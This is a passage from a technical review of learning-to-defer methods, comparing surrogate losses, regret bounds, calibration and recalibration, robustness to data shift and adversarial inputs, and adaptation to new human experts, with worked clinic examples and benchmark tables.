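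The one-vs-all classifier itself was clearly worse with 20 experts than with 4. With 4, it answered 88.45 per cent of cases and got at most 52 per cent of those wrong. With 20, it answered 83.90 per cent and got at least 60 per cent of those wrong, even assuming that every deferred case was an error.

Flat targets explain this only in part. A softmax depends on differences between scores, and the ideal differences are the same with 24 identical dermatologists as with one. For the photograph above, the first diagnosis should score log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 higher than the second in both cases. But the share of the training weight on diagnoses drops from 1 unit in 1.6 to 1 in 15.4. In the one-vs-all loss, the class targets do not flatten, since the optimum for each class output is still η_k, yet performance fell most with this loss. Perhaps the many expert problems dominate the training of the network's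 shared layers, but the experiments did not isolate this effect.

### Errors that spread between experts

A large pool of experts can also distort the estimates of their accuracy under the augmented softmax, because an error in one estimate can spread to the others. Errors do not spread this way under the one-vs-all loss. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) compared the two on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts. One always guessed, while the accuracy of the other three on five of the ten classes varied from 20 to 95 per cent. As these three improved, the softmax system's calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step, except for a dip at 80 per cent. The one-vs-all system's estimate for that expert stayed accurate throughout. The softmax error makes a guesser look skilled, which can mislead someone choosing an expert to consult.

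Another test in the same paper used 4 to 20 copies of one expert, who was right 70 per cent of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. The average ECE was about 2 per cent for the one-vs-all loss and 4.5 per cent for the softmax loss. Better calibration did not always mean better decisions, since the one-vs-all system was more accurate with 12 or fewer experts but less accurate with 20.

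The paper also added increasingly skilled simulated experts on real datasets. On skin lesions and galaxies, the softmax system was sometimes less accurate than a classifier working alone, while the one-vs-all system never was. The 2026 ImageNet results show that this advantage is not general.

### Training on one correct expert at a time

Liu and colleagues' remedy for large pools is to train on only one expert per example. They first considered choosing the highest-scoring expert and adding a deferral term to the loss if that expert was right. This makes the loss discontinuous. Suppose a right expert and a wrong one have nearly equal outputs of 0.3. When the wrong one moves ahead, the right one's term disappears and the loss drops abruptly by −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Gradient methods cannot handle such a jump, and this one lowers the loss when a wrong expert takes the lead.

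Their final method, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), considers only the experts who are right on the example and uses the one with the highest score:

φ(y, g) + φ(⊥_j, g), where j is the highest-scoring expert with m_j = y.

If no expert is right, the second term is zero. With the softmax, the denominator of the targets becomes 1 + V, where V is the probability that at least one expert is right, so the denominator is at most 2. For the 24 identical dermatologists, it is 1.6, and the most probable diagnosis again has a target of 0.31.

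On ImageNet with 20 dog experts, PiCCE reduced the error from 48.00 to 41.32 per cent with the softmax loss and from 66.56 to 42.25 per cent with the one-vs-all loss. Liu and colleagues also used MiceBone, a set of microscope images in three classes labelled by eight professional annotators. With all eight annotators, PiCCE reduced the softmax error from 16.72 to 13.35 per cent. With two, it did not reduce the error (15.17 per cent without PiCCE and 15.23 with it). All figures are averages of three runs.

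The consistency theorem for PiCCE requires a single most accurate expert at every input. At each input, adding that expert to any group must also raise the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding any other expert would. The theorem doesn't cover identical experts, because none of them is the single most accurate. PiCCE still works for the 24 identical dermatologists, because one of them receives all the deferral weight when the loss is minimized. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

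The second requirement can fail. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a mole or a melanoma. One expert always answers "mole", another always answers "melanoma", and a third uses the patient's history to get 60 per cent right on either condition. Exactly one of the first two experts is right in every case. With the softmax version of PiCCE, the expected loss is smallest when the first two experts have outputs of 0.25 each and the third has an output of zero. The system then makes 50 errors per 100 patients, while the third expert would make 40.

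Where the condition holds, the minimum of the loss also gives the best expert's accuracy, a, but not the accuracies of the other experts. The one-vs-all version of PiCCE outputs a directly. The softmax version outputs a/(1 + V), so recovering a requires the odds formula again, which can give values above 1 when the loss is not at its minimum.

### The gradients of five losses

Montreuil and colleagues examined how five losses for deferring to several experts change the scores on a single training example. These per-example gradients can reveal problems that don't show up when we look only at the minimum of the average loss.

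In the augmented softmax loss, the slope for option i is

(1 + r) · s_i − 1[i is the true class or a correct expert],

where r is the number of experts who are right. If six of eight are right, both the total upward push on the scores and the limit on the curvature are seven times what they are in ordinary cross-entropy. Montreuil and colleagues call this amplification. It makes training concentrate on cases that nearly everyone finds easy, at the expense of those where the choice between classifier and expert is close. In their synthetic test with 24 redundant experts, the excess deferral loss was 0.348, or about 35 extra errors per 100 cases. With a single expert the factor is never more than 2, so the effect is mild.

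PiCCE caps the factor at 2 for any number of experts, but it lowers the scores of all correct experts except the highest-scoring one. Suppose two dermatologists are both right and have outputs of 0.21 and 0.20. The slopes of the loss with respect to their scores are 2 × 0.21 − 1 = −0.58 and 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so a gradient step raises the first score and lowers the second, and a tiny initial gap can grow.

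Training can get stuck in a poor local minimum even where PiCCE is consistent. Suppose two experts make independent errors at some input, the first with an accuracy of 0.6 and the second with 0.5, and no class has a probability above 0.4. If the second expert has the higher output, its average weight is 0.5. The first then receives weight only when it is right and the second is wrong, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The outputs settle at 0.5/1.8 = 0.28 for the second expert and 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for the first. This is a local minimum, so the system keeps choosing the worse expert. At the global minimum, the first expert has the higher output, at 0.33.

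In a synthetic test by Montreuil and colleagues with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases where other experts were also right. Either choice is harmless on those cases, so the result demonstrates the mechanism more than the harm it can do. PiCCE also had an excess deferral loss of 0.238 in the test with 24 redundant experts. This problem doesn't arise with a single expert, because there is no other expert to suppress.

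For the linear loss that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025, let S be the total output of the true class and the correct experts. The slope for each of these options is −s_i · (1 − S), where s_i is the option's current output, so it does not depend on how good the expert is. The loss can rank two experts only through examples where one is right and the other is wrong. Similarly, with a single expert, an example that the expert gets right gives no preference between answering and deferring.

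The linear loss also gives a weak signal when the correct options have small outputs, because their combined upward push is S · (1 − S), where S is the sum of those outputs. At the start of training, with 100 diagnoses and one expert who is wrong, S is about 0.01, so the push on the true diagnosis is about a hundredth of what cross-entropy would give. This problem occurs even with one expert, and it gets worse as the number of classes increases.

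The asymmetric softmax has the right targets for the classes and the experts, but each expert estimate contains class scores. For any class k other than the highest-scoring one, the slope is

η̂_k − 1[y = k] − π_k · Σ_j (â_j − 1[m_j = y]),

where π_k is that class's share of T, the sum over all classes but the top one. Suppose the class outputs are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the second diagnosis is the true one, and ten experts with estimates of 0.6 are all right. The class part of the slope for the true diagnosis is −0.7, which would raise its score. The experts' part is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the total is 1.7 and the score goes down. After a small gradient step, the output for the true diagnosis falls as well. With one such expert the total is −0.46, so training still raises the score, only more slowly. The experts' part averages to zero at the minimum. Away from it, the interaction can grow with the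 size of the pool, and a measure of it in the curvature rose from 0.12 with one expert to 0.48 with 17.

The one-vs-all loss has none of these interactions between scores. Montreuil and colleagues' remaining criticism is that its class outputs need not sum to 1, which can distort the comparison with even a single expert. Their analysis therefore does not explain why one-vs-all classifiers deteriorated so much as the pool grew. It covers the gradients of the loss with respect to the scores, but in a network all the scores come from shared layers, and each expert adds another binary problem, at full weight, to the training of those layers.

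## Is it better to estimate the classifier and the expert separately?

Most of the losses discussed so far train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Another approach is to estimate the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy separately, then compare them. This approach is consistent and its targets are valid probabilities. In 2026 tests with several experts, one version was more accurate than every joint loss. Joint training should still do better when the model is too small to fit every case and the expert can handle the cases the model gets wrong.

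### Comparing two confidences

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automating a task includes deciding which cases the algorithm should get. They say that doing this well requires estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error on each case.

Mozannar and Sontag describe the resulting method and use it as a baseline. The clinic first trains an ordinary classifier on photographs and diagnoses, ignoring the dermatologist. It then trains a second model to predict whether the dermatologist is right. The system defers to the dermatologist if the second model's output is at least as high as the classifier's highest output.

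The consistency proof is short. Cross-entropy is smallest on average when the class outputs equal η, and the log-loss of the yes-or-no problem is smallest when its output equals the expert accuracy a. The best deferral rule compares a with the largest η_k. The class outputs come from a softmax, so they sum to 1, and the expert output comes from a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, the targets are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the class outputs and 0.6 for the expert output.

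The method also has a regret bound. Adding its two losses gives the same formula as the asymmetric softmax loss, and the two methods differ only in how they turn scores into outputs. Cao and colleagues' bound depends only on the outputs, so this method's excess deferral loss is also at most √(2 × excess surrogate loss).

### The 2020 case for joint training

Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained separately cannot adapt to the expert. In their example there are two classes and two groups of patients, and both the classifier and the deferral rule must be linear. The expert, a dermatologist, is always right about the larger group, where no linear boundary separates the classes. In the smaller group a linear boundary works well. A classifier trained on all the patients will probably suit neither group. It would do better to fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to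 the dermatologist.

A 2020 simulation of a similar situation used 200 random datasets, each with ten features and 1,000 training cases. The joint loss beat the separate method by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). That result used the re-weighted version with α = 0, which drops the true-class term whenever the expert is right. With α = 1, the only consistent setting, the joint loss only matched the separate method.

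The two-group clinic used earlier to test limited model classes shows why. In that clinic, separate training makes the same 40 errors per 100 patients as the consistent joint losses, because the melanomas in group B affect the class scores for everyone. With α = 0, the melanomas no longer affect those scores, because the dermatologist diagnoses them all correctly, and training can reduce both the loss and the errors to zero.

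With α = 0, the average weights in the loss are a for deferral and η_k·(1 − a_k) for class k, where a_k is the expert's accuracy on that class. These weights add up to 1, so the deferral output at the minimum is exactly a, and no odds formula is needed to recover it. But each class output is the probability that the class is k and the expert is wrong. If the dermatologist is right 40 per cent of the time on every diagnosis, the first class in the photograph, which has probability 0.5, gets an output of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The system then wrongly defers because 0.4 is larger than 0.3, even though its estimate of the dermatologist's accuracy is perfect.

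Joint training should therefore work better when the model is too small to fit all the cases, the expert is strong in a region the model can recognise, and the loss gives less weight to the labels in that region. Several of the realizable-consistent losses also reduce the weight of these labels. However, the clinic's jointly trained classifier may be useless on deferred cases if the dermatologist is away.

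The other argument from 2020 concerns small datasets, where the consistent version of joint training did have an advantage. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the others, joint training on 2,000 images gave 70.12 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.33 per cent for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference to the separate method having to train two networks. They also tried their joint loss with two networks and got identical results, but they don't say how many images they used.

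Overconfidence may explain more of the gap, since the separately trained system still answered most cases itself even when it had few training images. A network that has memorised a small training set gives nearly every image a top output close to 1, and few estimates of the expert's accuracy can exceed that. If this is the cause, the problem is the classifier's poor calibration rather than the decision to estimate the two quantities separately.

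The gap was smaller with more data. In the same 2020 experiments, the joint losses beat separate training by about 1 point on average on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. On CIFAR-100, they led by 1.6 points when the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes, and had no lead otherwise. On hate speech, with an expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.91 per cent and separate training 92.42. But when consulting the expert incurred a penalty, separate estimation did better in Narasimhan and colleagues' 2022 image tests.

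### The separate-heads loss

Montreuil and colleagues revived the method in 2026 for several experts. Their loss uses one network with a softmax output for the classes and an independent sigmoid output for each expert. With J experts, where m_j is the answer of expert j and â_j(x) the estimate of that expert's accuracy, the loss is

−log η̂_y(x) − (λ/J) · Σ_j (1[m_j = y] · log â_j(x) + 1[m_j ≠ y] · log(1 − â_j(x))).

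The total weight on the expert problems is λ, so each has a weight of λ/J. The system defers to the expert with the highest estimate if that estimate is above every class output. It must compare outputs, not raw scores, because adding 5 to every class score leaves the softmax unchanged but could reverse a comparison with the expert's score.

With one expert and λ = 1, this is the simple method with a shared network. Sharing layers resolves the objection about training two networks, but Montreuil and colleagues did not repeat the test with 2,000 images. All their tests on real datasets used at least five experts.

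At a fixed x, the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

D_C + (λ/J) · Σ_j D_j,

where D_C is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the class outputs, and D_j is the same quantity for expert j's accuracy and its estimate. Each divergence is zero only when the estimate is exact. The minimum is therefore exactly (η, a), with every expert's own accuracy in a, whatever the value of λ. Adding 23 copies of the dermatologist leaves the first dermatologist's target at 0.6 and the class targets at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

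### Is its regret bound special?

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the excess deferral loss is at most

max{2√2, √(2J/λ)} · √(excess surrogate loss).

A wrong decision raises the expected loss by at most twice the largest estimation error, and Pinsker's inequality bounds each estimation error by the square root of its divergence. If the weight per expert, λ/J, is at least one quarter, the excess deferral loss is therefore at most 2√2 (about 2.83) times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, for any number of experts. For example, an excess surrogate loss of 0.001 allows at most about 9 extra errors per 100 patients.

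The constant can be halved in most cases. The published proof bounds the error of a single class output by the total absolute error of all the class outputs, then doubles that bound. But a wrong choice between two classes involves two different outputs, whose errors add up to at most that total, so the doubling is unnecessary. If the choices that involve experts are treated as in the earlier bounds, the constant is √2 when λ/J is at least one half and √(J/λ) otherwise. With a constant of √2, the limit for an excess of 0.001 falls to 4.5 errors per 100.

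Montreuil and colleagues describe their bound as the only one in their comparison whose constant does not grow with the number of experts. That is true of the bounds they list, whose constants include √(2(J + 1)) for the augmented softmax and K + J for the linear loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed in 2025. They list no constant for the one-vs-all loss, but the calculation given earlier yields a constant of 1 for any number of classes and experts. The asymmetric softmax also has a constant that does not grow, √2, because its version for several experts has the same formula as the separate-heads loss with a weight of 1 per expert.

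The guarantee weakens as experts are added, whichever of these constants is used. Suppose every expert's divergence is 0.001, the weight per expert is one half, and the class outputs are exact. With one expert, the excess surrogate loss is 0.0005, which limits the extra errors to about 3 per 100 patients. With 32 experts, the excess loss is 0.016 and the limit is about 18 per 100.

### The 2026 comparison

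Montreuil and colleagues compared the separate-heads loss with five alternatives and an ordinary classifier that never defers. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy of the whole system, then that of its classifier if it had to answer every case. The second row of headings gives the number of experts.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10H | Covertype |
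|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Separate heads | 91.8 / 90.9 | 91.9 / 90.9 | 91.9 / 90.8 | 96.0 / 89.2 | 95.8 / 89.2 | 96.1 / 88.9 | 93.4 / 94.1 |
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 / 87.5 | 89.0 / 85.9 | 88.0 / 84.4 | 95.9 / 88.9 | 95.4 / 79.9 | 95.6 / 89.0 | 90.7 / 90.6 |
| PiCCE (softmax) | 85.8 / 88.8 | 86.0 / 89.5 | 85.9 / 88.0 | 95.4 / 88.9 | 95.7 / 89.0 | 95.3 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 91.1 |
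| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 / 83.1 | 82.7 / 77.2 | 78.3 / 68.0 | 95.9 / 89.0 | 95.2 / 74.7 | 94.9 / 47.0 | 89.9 / 89.2 |
| Augmented softmax | 81.5 / 90.2 | 79.0 / 89.5 | 71.2 / 87.2 | 95.3 / 88.9 | 95.2 / 88.8 | 95.1 / 74.2 | 89.9 / 90.7 |
| 2025 linear loss | 70.3 / 10.5 | 70.3 / 11.1 | 70.3 / 10.5 | 95.0 / 11.6 | 94.8 / 7.7 | 94.8 / 4.5 | 87.7 / 35.1 |

The CIFAR-10 experts were simulated. The best was right about 70 per cent of the time, each further expert was one percentage point worse, and whenever a worse expert was right, all the better ones were too. Additional experts therefore added no information. Each expert was equally accurate on every image, so the best rule was Chow's rule with a fixed loss of about 0.3. The test shows whether adding redundant experts harms the classifier, but not whether a system can learn which images an expert classifies well.

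The asymmetric softmax fell from 86.0 to 78.3 per cent as the pool of experts grew from 8 to 32, and its classifier fell from 83.1 to 68.0. Its loss is almost the same function of the outputs as the separate-heads loss and has a regret bound of the same kind. The main differences are that its expert outputs depend on the class scores and that each expert has a weight of 1 instead of one half. The result fits the gradient analysis, in which errors about the experts disturb the training of the classes. It also shows that a bound at the minimum of the loss gives little information about training.

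One-vs-all training has no such interference between scores, but its system still lost 2.1 points. Its class outputs come from separate sigmoids, and its expert problems have twice the weight. The experiment varied both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Montreuil and colleagues also chose the weight of one half using the same validation images that produced the reported CIFAR-10 figures.

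On CIFAR-10H, whose labels come from crowdworkers, the separate-heads system had the highest accuracy at every pool size, but only by 0.1 points with five and ten annotators and 0.5 with twenty. The standard deviation between draws of annotators was about 0.4 points. The system trained with the linear loss deferred every case and still reached about 95 per cent accuracy, so no system had much room to do better. The classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax collapsed in some draws with twenty annotators, but this did not show in the system's accuracy because the system deferred 99.8 per cent of cases.

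Most of the annotators' answers in this test were synthetic. The dataset has about 50 answers for each of 10,000 images, given by roughly 2,700 workers, so each worker gave fewer than 200 answers on average. Montreuil and colleagues used only workers with at least 200 answers and filled in the missing ones with predictions based on smoothed class frequencies.

Separate heads make a large difference only in some settings. In a synthetic test with two experts, one of them a rare specialist, the rules trained with the separate-heads, one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax losses all came within 0.3 errors per 100 cases of the best rule. With 24 redundant experts and 900 training examples, the separate-heads rule came within 0.02 errors per 100 of the best rule, while the one-vs-all rule made 29 extra errors per 100 and the asymmetric softmax rule made 30.

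### Accuracy and calibration on Covertype

Covertype is a set of forest records with seven types of tree cover. The five experts were other trained models, and the best of them was right 84.8 per cent of the time. The separate-heads system reached 93.4 per cent, half a percentage point more than a classifier trained alone. But its classifier would have reached 94.1 per cent without deferring. Deferral lowered the system's accuracy, so the gain came from its classifier being better than the one trained alone. Perhaps predicting the experts' mistakes helped the shared layers learn useful features.

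The system deferred 28.8 per cent of cases and was 0.7 points less accurate overall than the classifier alone, so the chosen experts must have been about 2.4 points less accurate than the classifier on those cases. Yet the system defers only when its estimate of an expert's accuracy is above its top class output. If both estimates had been calibrated on the deferred cases, the experts would have been more accurate than the classifier there, so at least one estimate was wrong on average.

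The system probably overrated the experts. It estimated their accuracy on the same training split they had learned from, and models usually do better on examples they have already seen. Picking the highest of five estimates also favours estimates that happen to be too high.

Comparing accuracies reveals a calibration error here, but high accuracy cannot show that the probabilities are right, since badly wrong estimates can still lead to correct decisions. Montreuil and colleagues report accuracy and coverage but no ECE. Their results therefore establish better decisions with large pools of experts, but the separate-heads loss is still known to be calibrated only at its minimum.

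### Learning to defer with a fixed classifier

Sometimes the clinic already has a classifier and cannot retrain it. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the example of a large language model, whose retraining could take weeks or months. They keep the classifier's scores fixed and learn only a deferral score for each expert. With one expert, no fee and the logistic loss, the second stage minimises

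−1[classifier right] · log(1 − q(x)) − 1[m = y] · log q(x),

where q(x) = σ(g_⊥(x) − g_top(x)) and g_top is the classifier's fixed highest score. Let b(x) be the probability that the fixed classifier is right. The best output is q = a/(a + b), which is above one half exactly when the expert is more accurate than the classifier. For the photograph, b = 0.5 and a = 0.6, so q is 0.545 and the system defers.

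This output does not show the expert's accuracy, because values of 0.06 and 0.05 would give the same 0.545 as 0.6 and 0.5. The method estimates whether the classifier or the expert is better, so it loses the main benefit of separate estimation, which is a probability that staff can read or adjust for a new fee.

Mao and colleagues prove a regret bound that adds the errors of the two stages. For one expert without a fee, a direct calculation gives a bound of √(2ε₁) + 2√ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the excess losses of the classifier and the deferral stage. If both are 0.001, the system makes at most about 11 extra errors per 100 patients. The second term alone bounds the extra loss relative to the best deferral rule for that classifier, which is the relevant comparison if the clinic cannot change the classifier.

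Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, also keep the classifier fixed. For the classifier and the expert, they each define an "ideal distribution", which shifts the data towards cases where that predictor has a low loss while staying close to the original data. The system defers where the ratio of the classifier's ideal density to the expert's is low. Estimating this ratio turns into a yes-or-no problem with the loss

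exp(−ℓ_C/γ_C) · ψ(s(x)) + exp(−ℓ_E/γ_E) · ψ(−s(x)),

where ℓ_C and ℓ_E are the losses of the classifier and expert, ψ is a binary loss such as the logistic loss, and a low score s(x) means defer. The temperatures γ_C and γ_E set how strongly the weights depend on the losses.

If the losses simply count errors and both temperatures are 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of exp(−2) = 0.135. For the photograph, the average weight is 0.568 for the classifier and 0.654 for the expert. The sigmoid of the best score is 0.568/1.222 = 0.465, which is below one half, so the system defers. As the temperatures approach zero, the weight of a wrong answer also approaches zero, and with the logistic loss the result is exactly the two-stage loss above.

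Soen and colleagues prove consistency when the losses count errors, but if deferring carries a fee, the classifier and the expert must have different temperatures. For a fee of 0.15 and an expert temperature of 0.5, the classifier's temperature must be 0.69. Because the temperatures are part of the training loss, each training run has the guarantee for only one fee. For other losses with equal temperatures, their bound contains an extra term that generally doesn't vanish, even with perfect training.

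The main experiments used equal temperatures and losses based on predicted probabilities, so the exact guarantee does not cover them. The fixed classifiers and experts were image networks of different sizes, trained on CIFAR-100 and medical images. Some settings included wrong labels, rare classes or specialist experts. On clean data the methods performed similarly. On corrupted data the density-ratio method usually ranked first or second across deferral rates. The strongest alternative was directly predicting the difference between expert and classifier correctness. It did best on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on skin images with a specialist expert, but failed badly on tissue images with a specialist, where one of the two density-ratio versions also lost accuracy.

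## Can the probabilities be repaired after training, and do they survive a change of data or expert?

A trained network stops short of the minimum of its loss, so its probabilities often need correcting. Recalibration corrects them with a calibration map, a simple function that moves each predicted probability closer to the observed frequency. The clinic fits this map on held-out cases. To correct the dermatologist's estimated accuracy, those cases must include the dermatologist's answers.

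### Three calibration maps

Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one number, T, before the softmax. The usual recipe, given in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), is to choose the T that gives the true classes of the held-out cases the highest likelihood. A T above 1 makes the outputs more even, and the top class stays the same. For example, T = 2.6 turns (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) into (0.50, 0.27, 0.23). (The temperatures in the loss of Soen and colleagues are something else, because they set weights during training.)

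Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, and turns a score g into σ(A·g + B). On a single sigmoid, temperature scaling is the special case with B = 0, so it cannot move an estimate across 0.5. If the system estimates a 0.55 probability that the dermatologist is right in cases where the dermatologist is right 40 per cent of the time, Platt scaling can correct the estimate with a negative B, but temperature scaling cannot.

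*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) lists isotonic regression among the non-parametric methods, which assume no fixed formula. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose the clinic sorts its held-out lesions by estimate, from lowest to highest, into four equal groups, and the dermatologist is right on 50, 70, 60 and 90 per cent of them. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two groups and assigns 65 per cent to both. If the clinic can send only some of the merged cases to the dermatologist, these tied estimates don't help it choose which ones.

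### Where the maps can be applied

The one-vs-all loss and the separate-heads loss of Montreuil and colleagues both give the expert a separate sigmoid. Predicting whether the expert is right is then an ordinary binary classification problem, so any of the three maps can be used.

The augmented softmax is harder to correct. In 2022 Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general procedure for it, because its estimate of the expert's accuracy can exceed 1 and its outputs all depend on one another. No general method appears to have been published since. Suppose the outputs are (0.20, 0.15, 0.10) for the classes and 0.55 for deferral. The odds formula then gives an expert accuracy of 1.22. Dividing all four logits by 1.5 lowers this to 0.80, but it also changes the class probabilities from (0.44, 0.33, 0.22) to (0.41, 0.34, 0.26), and the original ones may have been right.

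It may be possible to repair the class probabilities and the estimate of the expert's accuracy separately. The class probabilities depend only on the class scores, so they can have their own temperature. The logarithm of the odds estimate, g_⊥ − log Σ_k exp(g_k), is a single number, and Platt scaling can map it to the frequency with which the expert is right, giving a value that is always between 0 and 1. The system would then have to compare the corrected probabilities instead of the original scores. This is only a calculation, and there appears to be no published test of it.

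### Correcting one side moves the boundary

Suppose the system correctly estimates the dermatologist's accuracy at 0.6 but assigns a probability of 0.75 to its own top class, which is right only half the time. It keeps these cases and makes 50 errors per 100 patients, while the dermatologist would make 40. Recalibrating the estimate of the dermatologist's accuracy cannot help, because it is already correct. Applying the temperature of 2.6 from the earlier example lowers the system's 0.75 to 0.50, so it defers.

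Recalibrating only one of the two estimates can also make deferral decisions worse. Suppose the system estimates a 0.8 probability that the dermatologist is correct and a 0.75 probability that its own prediction is correct, when the true values are 0.6 and 0.5. It rightly defers. Recalibrating only the expert's estimate lowers it to 0.6, which is below 0.75, so the system now classifies the case itself. The ECE of the expert's estimate improves, but the team makes 10 more errors per 100 such patients. The two estimates can easily need different corrections. In one of Verma and Nalisnick's 2022 tests, the one-vs-all system was much better calibrated for the expert than for its own top class.

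Recalibration matters less when the system only ranks cases by its own uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studies models that label each pixel of an image. Temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35, hardly changed the ECE and had a neutral to negative effect on deferral quality. The paper's explanation is that a temperature rescales the probabilities without reordering them. This holds for yes-or-no labels, but with three or more classes a temperature can change which case has the higher top probability. For example, the outputs (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have a higher top value than (0.58, 0.42, 0), but at T = 2 the top values become 0.46 and 0.54.

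### What the ECE can miss

A poor deferral rule can have an ECE of zero, as in the earlier clinic example, where the system estimated for every lesion a 0.6 probability that the dermatologist would be correct. The average can also hide differences between groups of patients, such as adults and children. No calibration map can fix this, because it gives the same output to every case with the same estimate.

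The ECE also counts errors that do not affect decisions. Suppose a system overstates the dermatologist's accuracy by 5 percentage points everywhere, for an ECE of 5 per cent. Where the dermatologist is right 90 per cent of the time and the classifier 50 per cent, the decision stays the same. Where the dermatologist is right 57 per cent of the time and the classifier 60 per cent, the system wrongly defers and makes 3 extra errors per 100 patients. An error in one estimate changes the decision only if it is larger than the true gap between classifier and expert, and accuracy then falls by the size of that gap.

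*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The model gives each answer a confidence level, and the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level. This estimate can be less precise the farther the accuracy is from the threshold for deferring. If the accuracy is exactly at the threshold, deferring and not deferring are equally good.

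Grouping held-out cases by the difference between the two estimated probabilities would be a more relevant check than the ECE. Among cases where the system estimates 0.60 for the expert and 0.55 for itself, the expert should be about 5 points more accurate.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A calibration map may be accurate only for cases like those on which the clinic fitted it. If the clinic buys a new camera, the classifier may be right on only a third of the photographs for which the corrected output is 0.5. The dermatologist examines the patient in person and may be as accurate as before, but the network's estimate of that accuracy can also go wrong because it is based on the photograph.

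Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a change of data in fraud detection, using synthetic bank account applications and simulated experts. Pearson trained the systems on earlier months, then altered 20 per cent of the test cases by adding noise to numerical features and randomly switching categorical ones.

One of Pearson's two remedies adds a density score to the one-vs-all method, near 1 for familiar inputs and near 0 for unfamiliar ones. Multiplying the classifier's scores by it pulls the probabilities of fraud and no fraud towards one half. The density score also moves each expert's estimate towards that expert's average accuracy in training. If the network's estimate is 0.97 for an expert whose average is 0.80, a density score of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.83. The other remedy sends clearly unfamiliar cases to the experts with the best average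 records and uses the one-vs-all method for the rest.

The table gives the average cost per 100 cases in the 2024 tests, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm 0.056. Five experts took 40 per cent of the cases.

| Noise | One-vs-all | With density score | Unfamiliar cases sent to experts | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.55 | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.84 | 5.41 | 5.25 | 6.04 |
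| High | 5.89 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, the ordinary one-vs-all system did little better than choosing cases at random. Pearson measured calibration and reports that the density score lowered the ECE for both the experts and the classifier, but gives no figures. Later work has focused on deliberate attacks and changes of expert.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can change whether the model or the expert answers by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Suppose the gap between the deferral score and the top class score is a linear function of 1,000 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.02. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the gap by 0.6. In the one-vs-all example, where the deferral score is 0.41 and the top class score is 0, this makes the gap negative, so the model no longer defers to the dermatologist. Recalibration doesn't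 prevent this, because the attack changes the scores before the recalibration map is applied.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines two attacks on systems that learn the classifier and the deferral rule together. An untargeted attack makes the small change to the input that raises the surrogate loss most. A targeted attack pushes the system towards a chosen outcome, such as a particular diagnosis or deferral to an expert known to be poor. The paper's defence trains the network against a separate worst-case change for each class and each expert, and the paper proves an H-consistency guarantee for the resulting adversarial loss. In image tests, the defence improved robustness to both attacks while accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed competitive. The guarantee and test results concern decisions, and do not establish that the probabilities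 remain calibrated under attack.

### Experts not seen in training

A system trained on one dermatologist's answers has the wrong estimates when a new dermatologist takes over. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) give the system a small context set of cases that the new expert has already answered. A network summarises these cases, and the deferral score depends on both the photograph and the summary. One version gives more weight to context cases that resemble the current one.

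Their loss sums the augmented softmax loss over the training experts, and they prove it consistent. At the minimum of this loss, the deferral output for an expert with accuracy a is again a/(1 + a), so the estimate for a new expert can also exceed 100 per cent. (The published proof has 1 − a in the denominators, which does not change the order of the outputs.)

Adapting to the available expert matters most when experts differ widely. In a simulation, three experts were right 1, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, and one group of inputs was an even mixture of two classes, so the classifier was right on only half of them. The average expert is right 59 per cent of the time, so a rule based on the average expert should defer that group. If the worst expert is on duty, deferring gives 99 errors per 100 cases, compared with 50 for the classifier. The adaptive system deferred the group to the best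 expert but not to the worst.

In their 2024 image tests, Tailor and colleagues trained on ten simulated experts, then replaced five of them with new ones. Each expert was always right on a few classes and had a fixed chance of being right on the others. When the experts had different specialities, the adaptive systems were clearly more accurate than one trained for the average expert, and the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. The tests measured accuracy and coverage but not calibration.

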